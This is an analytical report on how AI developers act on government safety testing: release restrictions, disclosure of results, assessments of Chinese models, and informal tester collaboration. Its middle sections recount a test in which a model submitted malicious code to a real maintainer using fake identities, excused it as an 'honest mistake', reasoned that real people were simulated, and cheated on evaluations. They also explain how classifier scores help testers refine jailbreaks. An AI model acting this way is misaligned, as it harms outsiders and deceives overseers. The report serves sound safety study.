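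OpenAI tightened its safeguards because of the model's greater ability. It let only vetted users get help with large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and with exploits that chain several flaws together. The company says capability testing informed these choices. Government results may have contributed, but OpenAI does not say how much weight it gave them.

OpenAI set warning thresholds in advance for some of its own tests. A 30% jump between models on biochemistry questions would have prompted further investigation, but the actual increase was 1.35 percentage points. For a test of identifying proteins that bind to a target, the threshold was 50% accuracy. OpenAI's card gives no such threshold for UK AISI's or CAISI's tests, so outsiders cannot tell what government result would have led the company to delay release.

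Anthropic gave a broader reason for restricting Mythos Preview, writing in the abstract of its system card that the model's "large increase in capabilities" had led to the decision. A comment under the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* quotes Anthropic as writing that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's framework. Anthropic therefore seems to have relied on its own judgement rather than its formal thresholds. The Decoder also mentions a theory that the company lacked the computing power to serve the model widely.

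Anthropic's next step suggests that safeguards mattered more than the score. By June it had a more capable model, which it released in two forms. According to its system card, Fable 5 is available for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners may use it. OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-5.5 in April. Public access had widened even though capability had gone up, which would be odd if capability alone determined access.

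Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that OpenAI's comparable model was generally available. That limited what Anthropic's restriction could achieve. Anthropic could fairly reply that its model was better at exploits, or that some developer had to be the first to hold back. But if rivals don't follow, a developer that holds a model back may protect the public for only a few weeks.

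No developer has clearly said that a government's capability score led it to delay, restrict or cancel a release. Companies may be influenced in private, and both institutes had access to GPT-5.5 before its launch. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the release plan it had for its April model before the government tests.

Another reason to doubt that one score could settle a release decision is that a score for one version of a model may understate what the next version can do. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones more often than the earlier one. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, UK AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts where an earlier version had never succeeded.

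UK AISI's existing tests are also becoming too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in the institute's narrower cyber test set on every attempt, even with a tight token limit. The institute is now building simulations with active defences, which would be harder and more relevant to thresholds like OpenAI's, which refer to hardened targets.

The April scores were still useful to people other than the developers. UK AISI used the Mythos results to urge organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs, which they could do whatever Anthropic decided.

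### What developers publish about government tests

OpenAI gives a fairly full account of UK AISI's capability tests in the GPT-5.5 card, including scores, margins of error and the number of attempts at the simulation. It also includes the institute's unwelcome judgement that the model may be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks from start to finish by itself, and its warning that higher token limits would improve the model's performance.

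OpenAI describes CAISI's tests more briefly and without scores. GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on capture-the-flag challenges and a vulnerability-finding test, but specialists who probed it by hand saw only a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex. In biology, CAISI did not find a broad increase in GPT-5.5's national security-relevant capabilities over those of the helpful-only version of GPT-5.

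UK AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on narrow cyber tasks, though its lead was within the margin of error, while CAISI's specialists noticed little change. These findings may be compatible, since the institutes used different methods and compared GPT-5.5 with different models. Without CAISI's numbers, outsiders cannot tell how far the two accounts disagree.

OpenAI's reporting varies by model. Its GPT-5.6 card reports UK AISI's safeguard tests, but the safeguards chapter of its GPT-6 Astra card reports none.

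Anthropic had less to disclose about its September model, Mythos 5.1, because it had declined to let UK AISI test it before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern inside the institute and the wider British government. In the executive summary of the system card for Mythos 5.1 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.1, Anthropic cites outside testing by METR, a research non-profit, but bases its cyber findings on internal tests. It says the two models have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it has released. A UK AISI score would have been especially useful for this model because the institute had tested earlier ones and could have made the comparison itself.

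Google did not name the outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro, so readers cannot tell whether any of them worked for a government. NIST's announcement of CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not commit any of them to publishing the results. Each company can decide whether to mention a result after seeing it. When a system card contains no government findings, the government may not have tested the model, or the developer may have left the findings out.

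### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement. It downloaded the weights of recent models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, and ran them on its own cloud servers. These tests came after release, so they could influence only customers and the developers' later decisions.

CAISI wrote partly for customers from the start. In its first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, it found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security, and warned that their flaws might put application developers and consumers at risk. That November, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it had been the most capable Chinese model at its release.

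DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example of how much the choice of tests matters. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its technical report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In a report published on 1 May 2026, CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported result on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, where DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. The gap was much wider on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The scores were 32% and 46% on a set of cyber challenges, and 46% and 63% on a restricted set of abstract puzzles.

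CAISI combined the benchmarks with a method from the marking of exams, item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model therefore has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have a chance of about 76% and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

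DeepSeek may have chosen tests that made its model look better, or its training data may have included public test questions. CAISI was better protected against both problems because it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of the nine were not public.

CAISI's estimate also depends on its choice of methods. It gave equal weight to five subjects, so its single cyber benchmark counted for a fifth of the total, and it estimated DeepSeek's score on that benchmark from a sample of the tasks. It ran agent tests with a simple standard program and limited budgets, whereas a developer may get better results with tools designed for its own model. An American agency assessing a foreign competitor may also have an interest in the result, but CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Eight months is probably a better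 estimate of the gap than two, but it is not exact.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June without reporting any results for cyber capability, resistance to agent hijacking, or safeguards. CAISI tested all three, and NIST (2026) published the findings on 17 July. The model's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits without an obviously criminal purpose.

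The UK and US governments had a rare chance to publish a result before an irreversible release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published on 23 July. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, the same count OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.5 in April. But it reached only step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It also never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did in about 20.

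The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or other offensive work. Moonshot released the weights anyway, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and does not appear to have responded publicly to the assessment. This is weak evidence that developers ignore scores, because the capability results gave Moonshot little reason to delay the release. Better refusals would have provided only limited protection, since people who download a model can remove them.

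Z.ai handled the August launch of GLM-5.3 differently. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, also contains several cyber benchmarks, including ExploitBench, which CAISI had used on the previous model.

CAISI's report may have helped change Z.ai's behaviour, but the card does not mention CAISI, and Z.ai had another reason to be careful. In Z.ai's own tests, the new model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, and the company writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai's own score is the clearest case of a cyber score contributing to a delayed release. The card still gives no results for safeguards, which CAISI had also found missing.

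The delay also protected people only briefly. The weights are now on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where people downloaded them more than 400,000 times in a month. Z.ai had acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were released. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after the launch announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman was not neutral, because OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the concern is reasonable.

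Governments can influence a release only if they publish their results quickly. In Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months. The Kimi K3 assessment came out a week after the model's launch.

### Why ratings worked on carmakers

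Published ratings have changed what companies sell in other industries, including carmaking. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, introduced a crash test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier. Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, only three earned one of the top two ratings. No law required carmakers to pass the test, but they redesigned their cars, and good ratings became common within a few years.

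Car safety ratings worked partly because buyers want safe cars, so a poor rating threatens sales. A high score for cyber capability, however, makes a model more attractive to many customers. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.3 as state of the art at finding vulnerabilities while delaying the release of its weights for safety reasons.

A safeguard score rates safety, as a car's crash rating does, but the buyer of a model with weak safeguards is usually not the person it endangers. Some buyers prefer weaker safeguards for legitimate reasons. According to Axios, Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after American models declined to help. Agent hijacking is an exception, because the customer whose agent obeys an attacker is the victim. Ratings for resistance to hijacking might therefore change what developers sell even if ratings for misuse safeguards did not. CAISI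 has already compared models on resistance to hijacking, and found that none of the public attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2.

The institute can also buy a car from a dealer and crash it without asking the manufacturer. CAISI can similarly test an open-weight model on its own, but government testers need a developer's help to examine an unreleased model or one with its safeguards switched off. Car buyers get a simple grade from "good" to "poor", while UK AISI publishes percentages and step counts that few customers could use to choose a product. A carmaker sells the same design for years, which gives it time to recover the cost of improving that design, but an AI developer may replace its model within months.

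Some carmakers responded to the new test by strengthening only the side of the car that the institute tested. In 2016 the institute repeated the crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough to earn a good rating on that side too. The institute then began rating the passenger side. AI developers could likewise strengthen their safeguards only against the attacks that testers use. Testers would then have to keep changing their attacks, which would make scores harder to compare from year to year.

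## How developers respond to findings about a model's own conduct

Testers sometimes find that a model deceives people, cheats at its task or exceeds its instructions with no attacker involved. These are failures of alignment, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Such findings are harder for developers to act on than jailbreaks.

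### Why there may be no single fault to repair

Engineers can check each repair to a jailbreak by rerunning the reported attack. A report of bad conduct, however, records what the model did on one occasion, and the model may behave well the next time it gets the same task. Even if the behaviour recurs, engineers may be unable to trace it to one component, because a model learns its conduct from training on an enormous number of tasks. Training that rewards the model for finishing difficult work may also teach it to disregard reasons for stopping.

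Anthropic looked for a cause after four incidents in which its models attacked real systems during its own cyber evaluations. It could examine the training data, but in September 2026 it reported finding no single root cause. It did find biased reasoning in records from training, but this did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly encourage it. A government institute with access only to the finished model is unlikely to do better at finding a cause.

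The model's own explanation doesn't help much either. In July, Anthropic said its models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that claim in September, writing that it should not have relied solely on what Claude said it believed.

A developer can retrain a model on examples of good behaviour in the situation testers reported, but the model may then improve only in that situation. After an experiment in which AI agents developed methods for reducing alignment failures, Anthropic cautioned that its tests were only proxies for real behaviour. It had also not checked whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

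Testers also have trouble checking the result, because they have to establish whether the model will misbehave when it gets the chance. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls this a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring capability.

### Mythos 5's attack on a real software project

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models, which had to find protected data in a simulated network. The institute gave them internet access, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. It did not tell them to avoid deceiving outsiders, because it had seen no clear need for such instructions with models that had alignment training. Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, so this test could not affect its launch.

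UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort. After failing to solve the exercise by permitted means, Mythos 5 turned to a public software project whose maintainer was unconnected to the test. It submitted malicious code and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it and tried to add the code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

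The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. But the institute wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The activity began on 25 July, and the institute's security team noticed it on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

Faults in the test probably contributed to Mythos 5's conduct. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the data. XenoSpectrum reports that the model tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of ten such runs. But it also went beyond what it was allowed to do in some runs with adequate instructions, so bad task design cannot fully explain its conduct.

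### Telling the model that its target was real

During the test, Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it attacked them only because it had misread the situation, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for UK AISI by replaying the incident without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

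Agents on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the internet's responses. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would cause harm.

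The clarifications did not reduce the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials that included the full set of clarifications. Yet after about four clarifications, it usually said when asked that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it still continued in three of 25 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but the instruction clearly worked better than any amount of information about harm, so developers and users could try it. This is still a poor result for a direct prohibition, although a prohibition might work better in a model's original instructions than in a summary of its work.

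When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. The most common reason, given in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 12% of answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the researchers listed supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

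Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so an inability to interpret the evidence was probably not the only reason Mythos 5 made them. But the researchers had to infer its motives from its written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour. They also lacked information about its training, so they could only hypothesise that training had favoured finishing the task over judging the evidence fairly.

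Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day in October, covers the nine runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded the exercise's scope. When Anthropic replayed the main run from a particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic said that its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately but accepted that the underlying failures were not necessarily specific to cyber incidents, according to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

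### What Anthropic changed, and which incident prompted it

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three cases on 30 July, and the company later found a fourth. In each, a misconfigured exercise from an outside testing partner had left the model connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

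Anthropic made several changes in response to these incidents. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halted its internal ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It also built a classifier that ends a task when a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The internet-access trigger would not have helped in UK AISI's test, where that access was intentional.

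Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misconduct this severe. In June, it had judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's. It has since added tests for the behaviour in its own incidents, including an exercise with no permitted solution. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* shows that the later system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on whether the model would publish harmful content to public package registries.

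Other changes followed both sets of incidents. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of them UK AISI's. Anthropic's August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), also discusses the two incidents together. In it, the company announced new rules for outside testers and changes to containment, monitoring and the models themselves, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

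The training pause was costly, and UK AISI's finding may have contributed to it, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have paused for that finding alone. The October investigation was the clearest response to the UK AISI case alone. The two organisations let a few researchers on each side read the unredacted records for it.

Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" on 14 August, ten days after UK AISI's report, according to ITmedia's Japanese-language article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The company based the change on a range of behaviour in controlled tests, so the timing does not show that UK AISI influenced the decision.

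UK AISI detected its incident in three days, though it relied on a general security alarm because it had no monitoring designed for the exercise. Anthropic took much longer to detect its own. In a letter to the company, US Rep. Casar's office noted that one incident had gone unnoticed for roughly three months and that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI until after launching it, so the institute could not check beforehand whether the new model would repeat its predecessor's conduct. Ticong noted that the launch came only weeks after UK AISI's report.

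### Do newer models behave better?

UK AISI later tested Mythos 5.1 and seven other models in 100 simulated cyber exercises. Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model stopped short of this, they read its reasoning to see why.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
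|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

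The reasons behind these rates matter as much as the rates themselves. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but practical obstacles usually stopped it, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs, and its rate might have been higher in a longer test.

Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did far better than Mythos 5 in UK AISI's tests, with rates of 1% or less. They also improved in Anthropic's simulation of its own incidents, where Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and the newer models about 30%. Such figures depend heavily on the scenario, so a developer can't treat either the 30% or the 1% as the rate to expect in real use.

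The two organisations also explain the improvement differently. Anthropic attributes it to changes in training and has some experimental evidence for this. When it added more alignment exercises to a model's training, the model's reasoning was less biased on a test Anthropic had kept out of training.

UK AISI thinks the newer models may simply be better at recognising an alignment test. The possibility of being tested came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the reasoning of newer Anthropic models. Both explanations could be partly right. Anthropic's experiment does not settle the matter, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could also do well on a new test.

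OpenAI's newer models did worse on this measure, with the rate rising from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, since practical obstacles had stopped GPT-5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that unsanctioned actions could become more common as models improve unless developers fix the underlying alignment problems.

OpenAI focused its response to the July incident on the tests, calling for better standards for testing environments and practices, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. Anthropic's first statement similarly called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

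OpenAI went further after its own Hugging Face incident, and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to a company statement quoted by thezvi. This change could matter more than repairing any one model, because engineers could notice a problem before they finish training. However, the change is weak evidence that government findings influence OpenAI, since the company had a serious incident of its own to respond to.

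### Cheating and the recognition of tests

A model's conduct can also distort tests of its ability. On 21 July, a week before it discovered the Mythos 5 incident, UK AISI reported cheating that affected all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats when it earns credit in a way the test's designers meant to rule out. If the scoring program checks only whether the model found the hidden flag, cheating can earn the same score as an honest solution.

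If a model scores well by taking a route the test's designers didn't plan for, a developer could reasonably discount the score as a measure of the skill they meant to test. But finding that route may also take skill, and a criminal would not care about the rules of the exercise.

A model that obeyed the faulty instructions in July could not solve the exercise as designed, so one that disobeyed them had a better chance and would have looked more capable. A score can be confusing when nobody knows how the model got it.

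UK AISI has responded by checking more carefully what models do during its tests. It is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that a model can solve it by the intended route. It has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to investigate. By August it had scanned around 40,000 records of past evaluations for misconduct it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

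Test recognition is harder to deal with, because agents can learn a lot about their surroundings. In April, UK AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated test environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of a staff member and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

A model's recognition that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. A model that identifies its targets as simulated may attack more freely than it would attack real people, which makes it look worse than it is. A model that infers that testers may be judging its conduct may behave unusually well. GPT-6 Astra's outputs described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of UK AISI's simulated exercises, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real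 internet, so UK AISI left Astra out of its main analysis of the July incident.

The July incident is a strong argument against dismissing a bad result because the model said it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 attacked real people who it claimed were simulated. OpenAI has also found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model writes that nothing around it is real. In Anthropic's own simulations, however, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, and the company doubts how far those results apply elsewhere.

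Evaluators are also trying to make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. None of the models could reliably tell records of these tests from records of real use. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to take part in the research. This is better evidence of good conduct than finding no sabotage in an obvious test, but the study covered a limited range of situations and listed models' recognition of tests as a limitation.

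Making tests realistic can conflict with protecting outsiders. UK AISI no longer gives models open internet access by default in its cyber tests, and is building network controls that it hopes will keep the tests realistic. It is also introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. These precautions are sensible after July, but they make evaluators more dependent on simulations, which some of the newest models often recognise.

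## What informal contact with evaluators adds and what it costs

A formal report is a small part of the communication between government testers and a developer. During a test they also hold calls, exchange messages and share data, and some of these relationships continue between launches. OpenAI and Anthropic both say this contact helps testers find more. It also makes the testers more dependent on the companies they test, and the public sees almost none of it.

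### How regular contact speeds up a repair

When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, the two teams met as needed, about once a week. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received prototypes of unreleased safeguards, helpful-only models, internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could attack one part of the system at a time. It also built custom test configurations in response to the testers' earlier findings.

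Anthropic's work with UK AISI and CAISI began as consultations and grew into ongoing access for the testers at several stages of a model's development. During critical periods, Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with the testers and held frequent technical discussions. It showed them its classifiers' scores for their attempts to bypass its safeguards. It also told them how the safeguards were designed, what weaknesses it already knew about, and which specific requests it prohibited, so that they did not have to search for flaws without guidance.

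The scores help testers see which attacks are closer to working. Suppose a classifier scores each exchange from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. An ordinary attacker who tries two approaches sees only two refusals. A tester who can see that one scored 0.97 and the other 0.55 will drop the first and work on the second. If testers can also read the monitor's reasoning, they may learn what gave the attempt away.

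A tester may not know why an attack failed. The model may have refused, the classifier may have caught the answer, or the attack may have garbled the question so badly that the answer was useless. Anthropic therefore supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against progressively stronger defences and see where it failed.

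When an attack succeeds, the tester can send the developer the whole exchange and the settings that produced it. The developer's engineers run the attack on the same configuration, confirm that it works and look for the component that failed. If they can't reproduce it, they can ask the tester the same day. The two teams then agree on what to test next, using what the engineers know about recent changes and what the testers know about other attacks that nearly worked.

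Informal contact can save a lot of time. Suppose testers have six weeks and find one serious flaw each week. If they report everything at the end, the developer can make one set of repairs, but nobody has time to test them. With weekly reports, the developer can start on the first flaw five weeks sooner, and the testers can attack up to five repaired versions.

OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations", and it chose not to tie UK AISI's work to any single launch. Anthropic found that sustained work let testers uncover more complex weaknesses. The companies are probably right about safeguards, because every repair gives testers something new to attack. But the evidence is their own experience, and neither compared the two approaches directly. A longer collaboration also gives testers more hours, so some of the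 benefit may come from the extra time rather than the contact.

Informal contact also doesn't guarantee a working test. In April 2026, almost a year after this collaboration began, UK AISI received a misconfigured version of GPT-5.5's safeguards and could not verify the final version, even though a quick call should be enough to fix a configuration problem.

### Attacks that need inside knowledge

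Giving testers more access speeds up their work but makes it harder to judge real-world risk from their results. OpenAI points out that a real attacker would not see the monitor's reasoning or the details of the safeguards' design, and would not have an account exempt from bans. It says malicious users would have found it much harder to make some of UK AISI's discoveries.

Breaking the system is surely harder without the testers' privileges, but nobody has published how much harder. Without a figure, a developer can cite those privileges to discount almost any finding, and a critic can make the system sound easy to break by ignoring them.

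For example, OpenAI had turned off account enforcement, so UK AISI could not directly test whether the company would have banned a real attacker in time. OpenAI's view that it would have is a reasonable inference from the moderation flags.

Testers could separate finding a flaw from measuring how dangerous it is. One team would use full access to find the flaw. A second team, using ordinary accounts with bans switched on, would then try to find something similar. The developer would learn where the flaw was and roughly how long an outsider would need to exploit it. This would take more staff and time, and the developer would learn little about people who copy a finished attack.

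### Advice that leaves no record

Government testers also give advice. Anthropic writes that CAISI and UK AISI challenged its assumptions about what evidence it needed, how it should monitor a released model and how quickly it could respond to problems. Anthropic calls this outside perspective "invaluable" but does not say what the testers recommended or what it changed in response. Such advice could matter more than a report of one jailbreak because it may affect how a company judges every later model.

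Outsiders have no way to know whether a developer followed an evaluator's informal advice. If a tester warned on a call that a safeguard was not ready and the company launched anyway, there might be no written record of the warning.

Engineers are likely to speak more freely about a half-finished defence in private. A company that fears a negligence suit may also discuss a risk that it would hesitate to put in writing. But evaluators and developers could keep their conversations private and still publish each recommendation after the model's release, along with whether the developer accepted it and the reasons for any refusal.

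First-hand accounts from testers would help fill the gap, but they are scarce. UK AISI published only a few short paragraphs about its 2025 work with the two companies. It called the collaboration successful and said its evaluations had benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. It did not describe any disagreement over findings or how either company reacted to bad news. The institute's more substantial verdict, that OpenAI's safeguards had become much stronger, appeared in OpenAI's post.

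Testers have good reasons to be discreet, since they hold commercial secrets and need the same companies to give them access again. But needing that access would also discourage them from complaining publicly about a developer that ignored them.

In the United States, the formal arrangements are hard to examine, and records of informal conversations are even less likely to become public. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the government's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration then declined to produce key documents.

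### Judging a safeguard that one helped to design

In 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that outside evaluators have legitimacy because they are independent and free of conflicts of interest. In the same list of benefits, it called them constructive partners to developers. The American institute had a similar double role from the start, since NIST planned for it to test models and suggest improvements to them.

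These roles conflict when testers have to judge something they helped make. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier the company built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. Anthropic uses it to help detect misuse of Claude and says that early data suggest it works well. The partnership makes sense because the NNSA knows things about nuclear weapons that an AI company does not.

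If the NNSA later tested the classifier, its staff might be reluctant to criticise their colleagues' work. Even candid testers would probably look for the same warning signs that the agency had recommended, so they could easily miss a danger that the designers had overlooked. A team with its own list of dangers would have a better chance of noticing it. The same difficulty arises when an institute advises a company on what evidence would justify a release and then judges whether the evidence is good enough.

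Governments would lose a lot if they stopped giving advice. They could instead assign advising and judging to separate groups. UK AISI already divides its staff into groups with different access to information, but it says it does this to protect secrets, and it does not describe separating advisers from judges.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the timing of access

Because access is voluntary, a developer can decide when government testers see a model and whether the public hears about the testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. According to TIME, Google published a model card 22 days later with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations, in which it mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

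In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the safety commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The activist group PauseAI explains in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* that it organised the letter and that its members emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories also objected that Google would not confirm whether government agencies such as UK AISI had taken part in testing. They wanted the company to name its outside testers for every release and give exact testing dates.

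Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, that its models undergo rigorous checks during development, "including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after 25 March, but its reply could easily be read to mean that UK AISI had tested the model before its release.

As TIME describes the Seoul commitments, companies promised to report their models' capabilities and risks publicly, and to explain whether and how outside bodies such as government institutes had taken part in testing. These terms do not require a company to let a government test a model before release, so late access was not necessarily a breach. The critics had a stronger case on disclosure, since Google did not identify UK AISI as a tester until August and had earlier left a journalist's question unanswered.

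Google's product head for Gemini had said in April that the March version was "experimental" and that a card would follow once the model was ready for full production. This was a weak excuse, because Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The signatories asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, which would close that loophole.

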